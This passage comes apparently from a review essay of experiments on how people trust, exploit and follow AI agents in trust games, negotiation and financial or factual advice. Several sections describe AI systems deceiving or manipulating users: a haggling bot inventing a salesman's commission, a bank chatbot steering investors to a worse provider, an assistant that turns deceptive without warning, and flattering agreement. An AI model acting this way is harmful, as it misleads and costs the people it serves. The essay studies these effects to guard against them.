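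Two other experiments that Fu and colleagues summarise point the other way. Borthakur and co-workers found that people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI. Erlei and co-workers found that many people responding to offers preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. Paying to avoid an AI could reflect dislike, but it could also be sensible for someone who expects an AI to make worse offers.

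Dislike is therefore the weakest of the three explanations for most of these results. People seem more willing to take money from an AI for their own benefit than to give up their own money to harm it.

### Who pays when an AI represents someone

Suppose a woman who speaks little English has an AI negotiate the price of her used car. If buyers open with lower offers because they are dealing with an AI, their bias costs her money even though none of them has anything against her.

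The label is only one of the costs of being represented by an AI, as Dvorak's Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Two players who both cooperated earned 5 units each, and two who both defected earned 3. If only one defected, the defector earned 8 and the cooperator 1. A person who decided for herself, cooperated 56% of the time and met a partner who did the same would earn about 4.4 on average. ChatGPT always cooperated, so with the same partner it would earn her

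0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 1 ≈ 3.2

If the partner knew that ChatGPT was deciding, and so cooperated only 49% of the time, she would earn

0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 ≈ 3.0

She would lose about 1.4 units by delegating openly. About a fifth of this loss comes from the partner's reaction to the AI, and the rest comes from ChatGPT never defecting. Her partner would gain, earning about 6.5 units.

Someone who delegates a decision to ChatGPT could avoid the partner's reaction by not mentioning it. Participants in Dvorak and colleagues' experiment delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when the partner would know. Secret delegation was also fairly hard to detect. When 647 other people saw pairs of decisions, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, they identified ChatGPT's more often than chance in only one of the five games. When the decisions came with written explanations, they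 did so in four.

Ishowo-Oloko and co-workers (2019) found a similar reason to hide that a player is a bot. In their repeated cooperation game, which used true and false labels, bots that players took for humans got more cooperation than real humans did, but the advantage disappeared when players knew their partners were bots. Disclosure in such a game can cost both sides money, because both gain from cooperating.

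In the three-player game, players labelled AI were usually included in the deal but got a smaller share. Checking only how often they got deals would have missed most of the harm. A regulator could make the same mistake when trying to protect people who may be unable to negotiate without an AI, if it checked only whether they get as many deals as everyone else.

Companies that use AI to negotiate could benefit from people's willingness to accept worse terms when another person may gain. In Osaka, people accepted nearly every unfair offer from the AI when its points might go to another participant. For example, a furniture shop's haggling bot could tell customers that a salesman will lose his commission if they refuse its price, even if there is no salesman.

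## How experience and design change the bias

A customer who haggles with the same company's bot every month has a record of how it behaves, which most players in those games lacked. She may lose her suspicion after a year of decent prices. Whether that leaves her better off depends on whether her new trust fits the bot's behaviour and how fast she would notice if that behaviour got worse.

### Learning which partners pay

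Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, ran three experiments in which 975 people in Britain and the United States played a trust game with a choice of partner. One player, the selector, had 10 points and could keep them or give them to one of two candidates. If given away, the points tripled to 30, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could put one question to both candidates and read their replies. Every round brought a new pair of anonymous candidates, so selectors could learn how humans or bots tended to behave, but not how a particular candidate did.

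In most groups, half of the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. In the first experiment, bots returned 19.1 points on average, and human candidates returned 11.4. A selector who picked a bot therefore gained about 9 points more than by keeping the money, while one who picked a human gained little more than 1. The bots also kept their promises more reliably than the humans did.

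In the first experiment, nobody told selectors which candidates were bots. They chose humans in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%. Selectors could have recognized the bots by their messages, which were two and a half times as long as the humans'. By choosing the author of the longer message, they would have picked the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, but they did so in only 63%, even in the second half of the game.

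Selectors failed because they credited the bots' generosity to humans. They expected 13.7 points from bots (5.4 too few) and 12.8 from humans (1.4 too many). In groups without bots, expectations were about right. Selectors in the mixed groups still earned more because half of the candidates were so generous, but they made the best choice in only 57% of rounds, compared with 68% in groups without bots.

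The second experiment marked each candidate as human or bot for half of the groups. The table shows how selectors in those groups behaved.

| Candidates marked as human or bot | Humans | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen in the first two rounds | 53% | 36% |
| Points expected in the first two rounds | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Chosen in the second half of the game | 39% | 54% |

Selectors avoided bots at first, although they expected at least as much money from them as from people (the difference in expected points was not significant). So the early bias looks more like a preference for dealing with people than a belief that bots would cheat. A few rounds of better returns from bots were enough to overcome it.

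Marking the bots made selectors choose them somewhat less often at first, but selectors' trust became more accurate with experience. They still underestimated the bots, but by less than in the unmarked groups, and they learned to believe bots' promises and to discount those of humans. The third experiment, with 18 rounds instead of 10, had the same result. In its unmarked groups, selectors also came to choose bots more often than humans (50% against 41% in the second half), but they increasingly kept their points instead of investing, especially if their expectations were inaccurate.

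However, the bots were honest throughout. They had no memory of earlier rounds and kept returning about 19 points until the end. The experiments therefore show that people can learn that honest bots are trustworthy, but not what happens when a bot becomes dishonest. Selectors who have learned to believe whatever a bot promises may have trouble noticing such a change.

An exploiter could also take advantage of the candidates' anonymity, because selectors could judge bots only as a group. If a share *s* of the bots had kept all 30 points while the rest behaved as before, the average return from bots would have been 19.1 × (1 − *s*), which stays above the human average of 11.4 until *s* reaches about 40%. Up to that point, a selector who knew both averages would still prefer bots. Ratings for individual agents would solve this problem, provided that a dishonest operator couldn't replace a badly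 rated agent with a new one.

### Going on after losses

*Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) included untrustworthy partners. In the experiment, 148 people played 20 rounds of a trust game with each of six partners, some labelled human and some AI. A program decided whether each partner returned the investment, with a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75%.

At the start, people invested equally often in human and AI partners. Over the rounds they came to invest more often in AI, because they were less likely to stop investing after a loss if the partner was an AI. When an investment paid off, they reacted the same way to either partner. Investment in human partners fell faster the less often the partner paid, but the probability of a return had no significant effect on how investment in AI partners changed over time.

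That is poor calibration. In a standard trust game, the stake triples and a fair partner returns half of the total, so the investor gets back 1.5 times the stake. Investing is worthwhile only with a partner who returns money at least two-thirds of the time. If Tan's game had roughly those payoffs, people should have stopped investing with the two worse partners, whatever their label.

Tan and colleagues fitted a learning model to the choices and found a lower learning rate for bad outcomes when the partner was an AI. The same condition led the share-tipping customer in the theory section to overrate the app permanently. Choices about AI partners were also more random, meaning that they followed people's estimates less closely. Randomness alone would make people invest too often in bad partners but too rarely in good ones. Projected long-run investment was higher for AI at every return probability,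 so the lower learning rate for bad outcomes probably matters more than the randomness.

Jiang's selectors did not expect less from bots, and initial expectations did not differ in Tan's model either. The two experiments seem to disagree about whether there is an initial bias, but they offered different choices. Jiang's selectors chose between a human and a bot, while Tan's participants decided whether to invest in one partner at a time, which gave a preference for human company less chance to affect the decision. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 and exchanged messages with it. At first they cooperated with it about as much as people in an earlier experiment had cooperated with each other.

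Tan's result is harder to reconcile with Dietvorst's experiments, in which people became less willing to use a model after seeing it err. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* describes a similar finding by Dzindolet and co-workers. People who had never used a particular automated aid tended to trust it too much, and those who had used it relied on it too little, even when it was more accurate than they were. The kind of failure may explain the difference. People expect a forecasting tool to be right, so an error shows that it is worse than they thought. A partner who keeps the money hasn't malfunctioned, and a player may attribute the decision to chance if the partner is a program but to greed if it is a person.

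Dzindolet's group also found that people stopped neglecting the aid when they received continuous feedback on how its performance compared with their own. This feedback should also expose a bad aid, because people learn how accurate the aid is instead of being told whether to trust it.

### Fair conduct

Developers could also try to remove the bias by changing how an AI behaves. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the fair-agent study cited in the theory section, reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with a new partner each round. Partners exchanged messages before choosing, and participants knew whether their partner was a person or a machine. Each AI agent had one of three characters. Cooperative agents tried to help the other player, selfish agents pursued only their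 own interest, and fair agents weighed both players' interests but put their own slightly first.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans (*d* = −0.11, not significant). They cooperated much less with the selfish agents than with humans (*d* = −0.97), and also less with the cooperative agents (*d* = −0.52), even though the cooperative agents always kept their promises.

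Participants treated the most dependable agents worse than agents that sometimes broke their word. Many took advantage of the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners. Fair conduct seems to have reduced exploitation more than it corrected any mistaken suspicion.

It may even have given the agent some chances to put its own interests first. Participants also rated the fair agents as more trustworthy than humans, which could be accurate, because human players often broke their promises too. With human partners, people cooperated more with those they found trustworthy. With agents, however, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation far better than perceived trustworthiness did, and the agents that broke more promises seemed, if anything, slightly more intelligent. These are correlations, partly between agents with different characters,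 but they suggest that an agent can occasionally act in its own interest without losing people's cooperation, as long as it seems clever and broadly fair.

### Shared norms

In Wang's experiment, the best predictor of cooperation with both humans and agents was how much participants thought other people were cooperating. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) tried to change a similar belief, about what other people think is right.

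Their five studies, with 7,917 people, used a small invented society. A Helper could share money with a Beneficiary who had none, and a Punisher could pay to fine a Helper who refused. A Trustor then learned what the Helper had done and decided how much money to entrust to them. Bots could fill any role except the Trustor's. People shared with 86% of human Beneficiaries but only 59% of bots, and they punished 27% of refusals to share with a bot, compared with 48% of refusals to share with a human.

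The main measure, trust-gain, was the extra share of their money that Trustors sent to a Helper who had shared compared with one who hadn't. Human Helpers who shared with a human gained 54 percentage points, and bots that did the same gained 45. Human Helpers who shared with a bot gained only 36, mostly because Trustors were lenient towards humans who refused to share with a bot.

Trust-gain, like discrimination between good and bad advice, measures how strongly people respond to conduct rather than how much they trust overall. The lower trust-gain for bots means that Trustors took less notice of whether a bot had behaved well. Raising it should make trust more accurate if sharing predicts later honesty. Makovi and colleagues found that sharing did predict trustworthiness in their game, but a programmer could easily write a bot that shares in public and then keeps whatever Trustors send.

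About a year later, Makovi and colleagues invited Trustors back and told them that 93% of people in a similar study thought that Helpers should share. The trust-gain for bots rose from 44 points to 55, with no clear change for people who shared with bots. The final study randomly assigned Trustors to receive either a message about the norm or no message. This time, the trust-gain rose instead for people who shared with bots, from 37 points to 46, with no clear change for the bots themselves.

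Pooling the two studies gives a positive effect for people who share with bots and an uncertain effect for bots. Even the positive effect needs some caution, because the analysis excluded participants who didn't believe the message. In the final study, this removed people only from the group that had received a message, so the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

Rewards and fines can enforce a norm of cooperating with machines where information doesn't. *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which nearly 2,000 people could pay into a shared pot that benefited everyone. Letting players reward each other raised cooperation with partners they took to be machines, as did letting them punish each other, but only the two together raised it to the level seen with human partners. This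 is weak evidence about trust, since someone who pays in to avoid a fine may think no better of the machine.

### Groups that hide who did what

The gap can also disappear without any incentive. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played a similar game in groups of three humans and one bot. The bot had a human label in some groups and an AI label in others. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and decided how many to put in a shared pot, which grew by half and was then split equally among all four. Players saw the group's total but not individual contributions.

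Average contributions in the two kinds of group differed by 0.4 tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from about 4 tokens fewer with an AI label to 3 tokens more. Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect is smaller than 5 tokens, a limit they set after registering their plan. The analysis also treats group members as independent, although they reacted to the same totals, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider. Even so, a large penalty for the AI label is unlikely.

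People's contributions also did not differ significantly with the bot's behaviour. The bot always gave everything in about a third of the groups, matched the group's previous average in another third, and gave nothing in the rest. If each human gives 40 tokens and the bot gives nothing, the pot grows from 120 to 180 and every player gets 45 back. The humans end the round with 105 tokens and the bot with 145. If the bot had also given 40, all four would have had 120. Its free-riding leaves each person 15 tokens worse off per round, and people can't tell from the totals who is responsible.

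In this setting, people treated the AI as an equal because they couldn't see what it did. Participants who knew their group included an AI rated it, on average, as trustworthy and fair. Hidden contributions would make a human freeloader just as hard to detect, but an operator can place the same freeloading program in thousands of groups at once.

### Telling people what an AI is like

*Predicting the Machine* (2026) is unusual in measuring accuracy as well as cooperation. In its first study, 794 people played a repeated game with a shared pot and forecast what the other players would do. Their errors were larger for AI players than for humans, and were consistently in one direction. They also responded less to norms of generosity when playing with AI. In a second study, with 314 people, describing the AI as having intentions instead of as a mechanism made forecasts considerably more accurate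 and narrowed the gap in cooperation.

This is better evidence of improved calibration than a rise in trust ratings would be. But the description changed only people's initial expectations, not how they learned from results, so they would be no quicker to notice if the AI began to behave differently.

The improvement also depends on how accurately the description fits the particular AI. A player who hears that an AI "wants the group to do well" will make worse forecasts if it is programmed to take what it can. People seem ready to accept such descriptions. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that statements about an AI made it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. ASU News' *Friend or foe?* reports that such statements could make people's experience worse as well as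 better. An AI's operator usually writes its description, and often has a reason to make it flattering.

Appearing to have intentions does not always help an AI either, since those intentions could be bad. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, people may trust an AI less when it appears to have more agency.

### Human-like design

Giving machines human-like features has not reliably made people treat them more like people. Wang and colleagues note that human-like faces and emotional expressions had done little for cooperation in earlier experiments. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on both studies with Makovi, speaks of "disappointing results" in *Groundbreaking psychology research sheds light on the trust dynamics of human-machine collectives* (Dolan, 2023). When Raj and colleagues gave an AI author a name and a picture, ratings of its writing did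 not reliably change.

A name seems to have had more effect on financial advice. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky with people in relationships. Participants imagined inheriting $10,000 and chose between a risky fund and a safe one. Then either their romantic partner or a robo-adviser, a program that recommends investments, suggested switching to the other fund. In the first experiment, with 301 people, those advised by their partner were more willing to switch.

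In the second experiment, with 298 people, some robo-advisers were named "Alex". People were as willing to follow Alex as to follow their partner, and more willing to follow Alex than an unnamed adviser. Their feeling that the adviser cared about them explained this better than their belief in its skill did. The choices were hypothetical, and people may be more careful with real savings.

The name "Alex" didn't help people choose well, because they couldn't judge the quality of the advice from the name. The adviser always recommended the fund that the participant had just rejected, so people who preferred the safe fund were advised to take the risky one, and vice versa. Hermann warns that designers should aim for calibrated trust instead of as much trust as possible.

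A human name is useful for manipulation because it changes what users believe about an AI agent's aims, which they find harder to check than its competence. If a bank's AI adviser earns a commission on one of the funds, calling it Alex makes customers feel that it cares about them without changing the commission. A real partner can serve the same purpose. In two further experiments, with 445 and 376 people, participants were as willing to follow a partner who had used AI as one who hadn't. A chatbot's poor recommendation may therefore become much more influential when a husband passes it on to his wife.

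*AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (Georgia Tech, 2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni that suggest the opposite. In the first, people answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more human-like they found the AI, the less often they changed their answer. In the second, people made moral judgements, such as what to do when a restaurant has undercharged them, with advice from a voice agent. They liked the human-like agent better but followed the robotic one more. In a driving simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind.

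Hermann and Alberhasky asked people how likely they were to follow advice, while Scott-Sharoni recorded whether they changed their answers, so the conflict may be another case of people acting differently from how they say they would. The tasks also differ, and having an adviser who cares may matter more to someone deciding about an inheritance than to a trivia player, who only needs the right answer. Georgia Tech attributes Scott-Sharoni's results to the tendency to see machines as more objective than people, an explanation that fits the trivia questions better than the restaurant bill.

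Georgia Tech treats the lower compliance as a problem because people must obey some systems to stay safe. But a trivia player should change an answer only if the AI is right. If human-like agents make people resist correct and incorrect answers equally, they only make people indiscriminately cautious, like User B in the first section.

Scott-Sharoni's remaining experiment, a Prisoner's Dilemma, suggests that a human-like manner can sometimes protect people from exploitation. She predicted that people would retaliate against a human-like agent that failed to cooperate, and they did become less willing to cooperate with it over time. Those who played with the robotic agent showed no such change, much as Tan's participants kept investing in AI partners that had kept their money. A company that wanted to cheat its customers gradually might therefore do better with a robotic agent than a human-like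 one.

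## Does distrust protect people from bad AI advice?

A company that wants to cheat its customers through an AI adviser has to overcome any distrust of AI they already have. That distrust protects customers only if they act on it and the advice they ignore is mostly bad. Many experiments measure how far people follow an AI's advice, and several recent ones use deliberately wrong advice. Very few experiments also record what each participant thought of AI beforehand.

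### Preferring a human adviser and following either

Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes, psychologists at City St George's, University of London, ran the most direct test of whether people who prefer human advisers resist AI advice. They published the results in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin* in November 2026. Antipov (2026) describes their three experiments with more than 1,250 people in *Ненавидите нейросети?* (Russian for "Do you hate neural networks?").

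Participants first said whether they would rather get financial advice from a person or an AI, and most chose a person. They then studied an investment and decided how much to put in. A randomly assigned human or AI adviser made a recommendation, and participants could change the amount before they won or lost real money. In all three experiments, AI advice changed their decisions about as much as human advice did.

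Musso (2024), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, reports two experiments from an earlier stage of the project, with 716 people. Musso and Kappes's poster of the same title explains the measures. Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), where 50 meant indifference. They then invested over 32 rounds in one experiment and 26 in the other. Weight of advice averaged 0.43, so people typically moved a little under halfway to the recommended amount.

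The average preference was 56.78, only slightly on the human side of indifference, so the similar influence of AI and human advice is weak evidence about people who hate AI. In these experiments, people who strongly preferred either human or AI advisers took more advice from the kind they preferred.

In one of the 2026 paper's three experiments, participants who trusted AI less were more likely to choose a human adviser, but the AI's recommendations influenced them no less. This need not contradict the earlier result about strong preferences, because trusting an adviser is different from preferring one to another. Someone may distrust AI but distrust bankers even more. A test for a trend across all participants can also miss an effect confined to a few people with extreme views.

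If the result about trust is right, distrust protects people mainly by affecting whom they ask for advice. A saver who distrusts AI and can choose her adviser will avoid the AI's bad advice, but she will also miss its good advice. Once she has received the AI's recommendation, her distrust does little to protect her.

Musso and Kappes think that different things determine whom people prefer and whose advice they use. The Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, in *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, reports that they compare this to learning, where a person may prefer watching videos but learn more from reading. The preference question probably contributes too, because it makes people compare two advisers, whereas in the experiment they received advice from only one. A saver who expects a human's advice to turn out well 75% of the time and an AI's 65% of the time would prefer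 the human but have reason to listen to either. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants chose how far to move, and a small difference in belief should have produced a small difference in movement.

In the earlier experiments, people's stated intention to take advice from a source was a better predictor of whether they actually took it than their answers on the preference scale. A pollster would probably learn more about reliance by asking "Would you change an investment if an AI advised it?" than by asking which adviser people like.

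Other research on investment advice has produced conflicting results. Merkle (2025), cited in Greubel, Guhling and Herweg's *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (2026), found that people were more likely to follow ChatGPT's investment recommendations than a financial professional's. But The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* describes a survey in which 3,600 Americans imagined receiving stock market advice from human experts, an AI or both, and were generally less willing to follow it when AI was involved. They had no money at stake, which may explain why they differed from Musso and Kappes's investors. A meta-analysis in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* separates people who only evaluate advice from those who must decide whether to follow it.

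Musso and Kappes did not examine whether the advice was accurate or profitable, so their experiments can't show whether people who resisted AI avoided losses or missed gains.

### Advice from a chatbot with something to sell

Greubel and colleagues designed an investment choice with a provably correct answer. Participants decided how much of a regular income to put into a savings plan, then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same fictional stock index. One provider charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage of the final value. The cheaper provider overall depended only on how much the participant paid in.

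The final value of a plan is proportional to

(payment − purchase fee) × (1 − percentage fee)

In an invented example, provider A charges £1 per payment and 10% of the final balance, while provider B charges £4 and 5%. Someone who pays in £20 a month keeps £17.10 of each payment with A and £15.20 with B, before any growth. Someone who pays in £100 a month keeps £89.10 with A and £91.20 with B. At £58 a month, the two providers leave the saver with the same amount. Growth multiplies both figures by the same amount, so attitude to risk can't explain choosing the wrong provider.

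*How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (University of Bayreuth, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,700 participants whose pay depended on their choices. Without advice, about 64% chose the better provider. The share rose to about 87% when a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini recommended the better provider, and fell to about 34% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues put the gain at 23.6 percentage points and the loss at 29.3. With effects of that size, a chatbot improves the average investor's choices only if it promotes the better provider more than about 55% of the time.

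Some participants learned that the chatbot belonged to their bank, which could profit from their choice. Another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor chose the provider that the chatbot promoted. Knowing about the bank's interest did not measurably weaken the chatbot's influence. Salvi and colleagues (2026), whom Greubel and colleagues also cite, found something similar in shopping. Persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products more often, and disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce the effect.

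An investor who distrusts the bank still has to choose a provider, and may not know how to compare the fees. Among people who invested small amounts, only about 28% chose correctly without advice. They would have done better following a chatbot that picked a provider at random. Distrusting the bank's chatbot would have cost them money unless they also had a better way to choose.

People who invested larger amounts chose correctly more than 87% of the time without advice, but less than 50% of the time when an AI misled them. The University of Bayreuth concludes that AI can talk financially capable people out of good choices. These investors did score higher on financial literacy, but some may have chosen correctly by luck because they looked only at the percentage fee. About 72% of the small investors and 87% of the large ones chose the provider with the lower percentage fee, which was the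 right choice only for the large investors.

Human advisers who stood to earn a commission also steered investors, but less effectively than the bank's chatbot. The chatbot raised the share of good choices by 9.9 percentage points more than the human advisers did when it promoted the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when it promoted the worse one. Most of the human advisers were ordinary participants. In an additional test, people who worked as financial advisers were more influential than these participants but less influential than the AI.

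This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the AI label, because the chatbot and the humans wrote their own arguments. A bias against AI may have reduced the chatbot's influence without cancelling its advantage in arguing. The chatbot and the humans used similar arguments and sent about the same number of messages, but the chatbot's were longer. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot argued more persuasively, based on GPT-5 mini's ratings of the transcripts. As they say, this evidence is tentative, partly because the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, which may rate its own style more highly.

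The neutral chatbot also made investors less selective than they would have been using their own judgement. If choosing the promoted provider counts as following the advice, they followed the chatbot 87% of the time when it was right and 66% when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. If they had ignored the chatbot, their choices would still have matched good advice 64% of the time and bad advice 36% of the time, a difference of 28 points.

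Investors followed human advisers less than they followed the bank's chatbot, but were only slightly better at recognising when a human was misleading them. Discrimination was 13.6 points with human advisers and 9.9 with the chatbot, a difference of 3.7 points.

### Warnings about a biased AI

The bank's chatbot openly tried to sell something, but an AI can also influence people while helping them with another task. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (*Science Advances*, 2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about political questions with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side. Participants' opinions moved toward that side, and most did not notice that the assistant was biased. Warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

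A warning may do little here because the user accepts the assistant's half-sentences to save typing, without weighing them as recommendations. She ends up with a paragraph under her own name arguing for the assistant's position. To use the warning, she would have to notice which of her sentences favor that position and ask whether she would have written them without the assistant.

Labels on openly persuasive messages have also had little effect. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw the argument labeled as written by an AI, others saw it labeled as written by a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved opinions by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels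 did not significantly change this effect.

That result is less worrying than the one about writing assistants. Readers can check an argument's reasoning no matter who wrote it, so being persuaded by a good argument from an AI isn't a mistake. But a photograph's value as evidence depends on where it came from, which may be why the AI labels that Wittenberg and colleagues put on misleading images reduced belief a little. Labels are unlikely to help against an argument that leaves out an important fact, because the reader can't tell what is missing.

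### Following wrong answers

Factual questions and puzzles make it easier to see whether people can tell good advice from bad. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School gave 1,372 people reasoning problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether its answers were right.

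The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that people accepted correct AI answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80%. Shaw and Nave use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. The table compares these figures with those for Greubel's investors.

| What people responded to | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Discrimination |
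|---|---|---|---|
| Greubel and colleagues, neutral chatbot | 87% | 66% | 21 points |
| Greubel and colleagues, no advice (choices that would have matched it) | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| Shaw and Nave, AI assistant | 93% | 80% | 13 points |

Even 13 points may overstate how well Shaw and Nave's participants scrutinised the AI. Some people who accepted a correct answer would have solved the problem without help, and some who accepted a wrong one would have made the same mistake on their own. The rates also can't show whether participants were biased against AI, since nobody was told that the same answers came from a human.

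Shaw and Nave did measure trust, and their result seems to conflict with Musso and Kappes's. Dolan's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable* (2026) reports that people with more trust in AI were more prone to cognitive surrender. This fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people who reported more trust in ChatGPT on a task followed its advice more. The results may conflict because a sceptic can work out the answer to a puzzle herself, but an investor can't check a recommended amount that way. If so, distrust might protect people only when they can do the task without the AI.

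However, trust was not randomly assigned. People who enjoy working through puzzles may both trust AI less and catch more of its errors. If so, making someone more distrustful would not make them better at puzzles.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied declining to answer, an option that most advice experiments leave out. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Some could get an answer from an AI, and everyone could leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

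The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the results don't show how often people who use AI typically make errors. Several stronger models they tried often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

With no money at stake, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and people with access to it got 9.2% right. Access to AI also nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, which fell from 36% to 6% of questions in the first experiment. In one experiment that asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, access to AI raised the average from 29.6 to 75.9. Some people must have given up correct answers for the AI's wrong ones, because the group with access answered more questions but got fewer right.

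Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Knowing that would have made the advice easy to reject, but ordinary users don't have such information. Someone whose chatbot usually answers film questions correctly has some reason to believe it about a uniform.

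Paying people for correct answers and charging them for wrong ones made them only slightly more careful. In the third experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining. Those with access to AI consulted it on an average of 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 without the payments, and the share they got right rose from 10% to 17%. They still declined only 2% of the questions. Based on these averages, they lost about 38 cents over six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without AI.

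In Marcoccia and colleagues' last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Without payments for accuracy, people declined 1% of the questions when they saw it and 35% when they didn't. Musso and Kappes's low-trust participants preferred to ask a person, but distrust may not keep people away from AI, because a search engine may show them an AI summary they didn't ask for. Marcoccia and colleagues did not compare people by their opinion of AI, so it is unclear whether distrustful people also stop saying "I don't know" when an AI's answer appears.

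None of these experiments included a group that received equally wrong answers from a person. A friend who confidently described the wrong uniform might have misled people just as much. The experiments show that people can over-rely on AI, but not whether a bias against AI makes this less common than over-reliance on people.

### When a helpful assistant starts to mislead

The bots in Jiang's trust game stayed honest throughout, so the game couldn't show how quickly people would notice a change. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) tested such a change. People answered questions about videos with an AI assistant over three rounds. For some of them, a deceptive assistant took over without warning in the last round and gave wrong answers.

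Most people seem to have accepted the deceptive assistant's answers. In that round, only about 20% of answers from people who had not watched the relevant part of the video were correct. People were somewhat less confident when they had not watched the relevant part, so they had some sense of their own ignorance, but confidence stayed about the same whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent.

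Such a user can't easily notice the change. She relied on the assistant because she had not watched the video, and she would need to know about the missing scene to catch the error. An exploiter could therefore be dishonest only about things the user can't check, as with the cheaper hotel that the holiday assistant never listed.

Users may also be satisfied with advice that harms them. In an experiment at the University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University, 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI that could have a hidden motive. According to The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users*, those with a biased AI chose poor options far more often but still rated it "very helpful", so customer ratings would not have revealed the problem. Subtle bias in ordinary advice was enough to sway them, without aggressive sales tactics.

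These experiments tested people who had no particular reason to suspect the AI. They show that people can't reliably detect bad advice by how satisfied or confident they feel, but someone who started out hostile to the AI might have looked harder for a motive behind its advice.

### Disagreement and flattery

Distrust can also fail to protect people when they distrust the wrong advice. In a study of 482 adults, Atamer and colleagues (2026) found that participants grew more confident when an AI agreed with them and dismissed it when it disagreed. Similarly, the man in the theory section believed a chatbot only when it told him that his mole was harmless.

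IÉSEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* describes three experiments by Silvia Dello Russo and a co-author, which had consistent results. When events had gone as people expected, they tended to dismiss an AI that contradicted them, often assuming it was malfunctioning. When something unexpected had happened, they stopped trying to solve the original problem themselves. On this account, people's resistance to AI depends on how well they think they understand the situation. A saver may reject an AI's sound warning while her shares are rising as expected, but be easily influenced by it when they suddenly crash.

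A calculation with invented numbers shows what selective doubt costs. A user is right about 60% of a set of yes-or-no questions, an AI is right about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that they agree is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

The user is right about 78% of the time (0.42 / 0.54) when she and the AI agree, but only about 39% (0.18 / 0.46) when they disagree. If she raises her confidence to 78% after agreement and leaves it at 60% after disagreement, her average confidence is about 70%. But she hasn't changed any answers, so she is still right only 60% of the time. If she had deferred to the AI in every disagreement, she would have been right 70% of the time.

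Her extra confidence after agreement is reasonable if the AI reached its answer independently. But if the AI flatters her by always agreeing, its agreement carries no information, and she still becomes 78% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time. She would also see no disagreement that could make her more cautious.

This kind of selective doubt would be hard to see in average weight of advice, which leaves out cases where the advice matches the person's first answer. A researcher could record a reassuringly low weight for someone whose confidence a flattering AI had inflated. The usual tests of good and bad advice can also mislead. The user in the example matches the AI's answer 60% of the time when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong, so a researcher who recorded only her final answers would credit her with 20 points of discrimination, more than Shaw and Nave's participants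 showed. The researcher would have to ask for her answer and confidence both before and after the advice.

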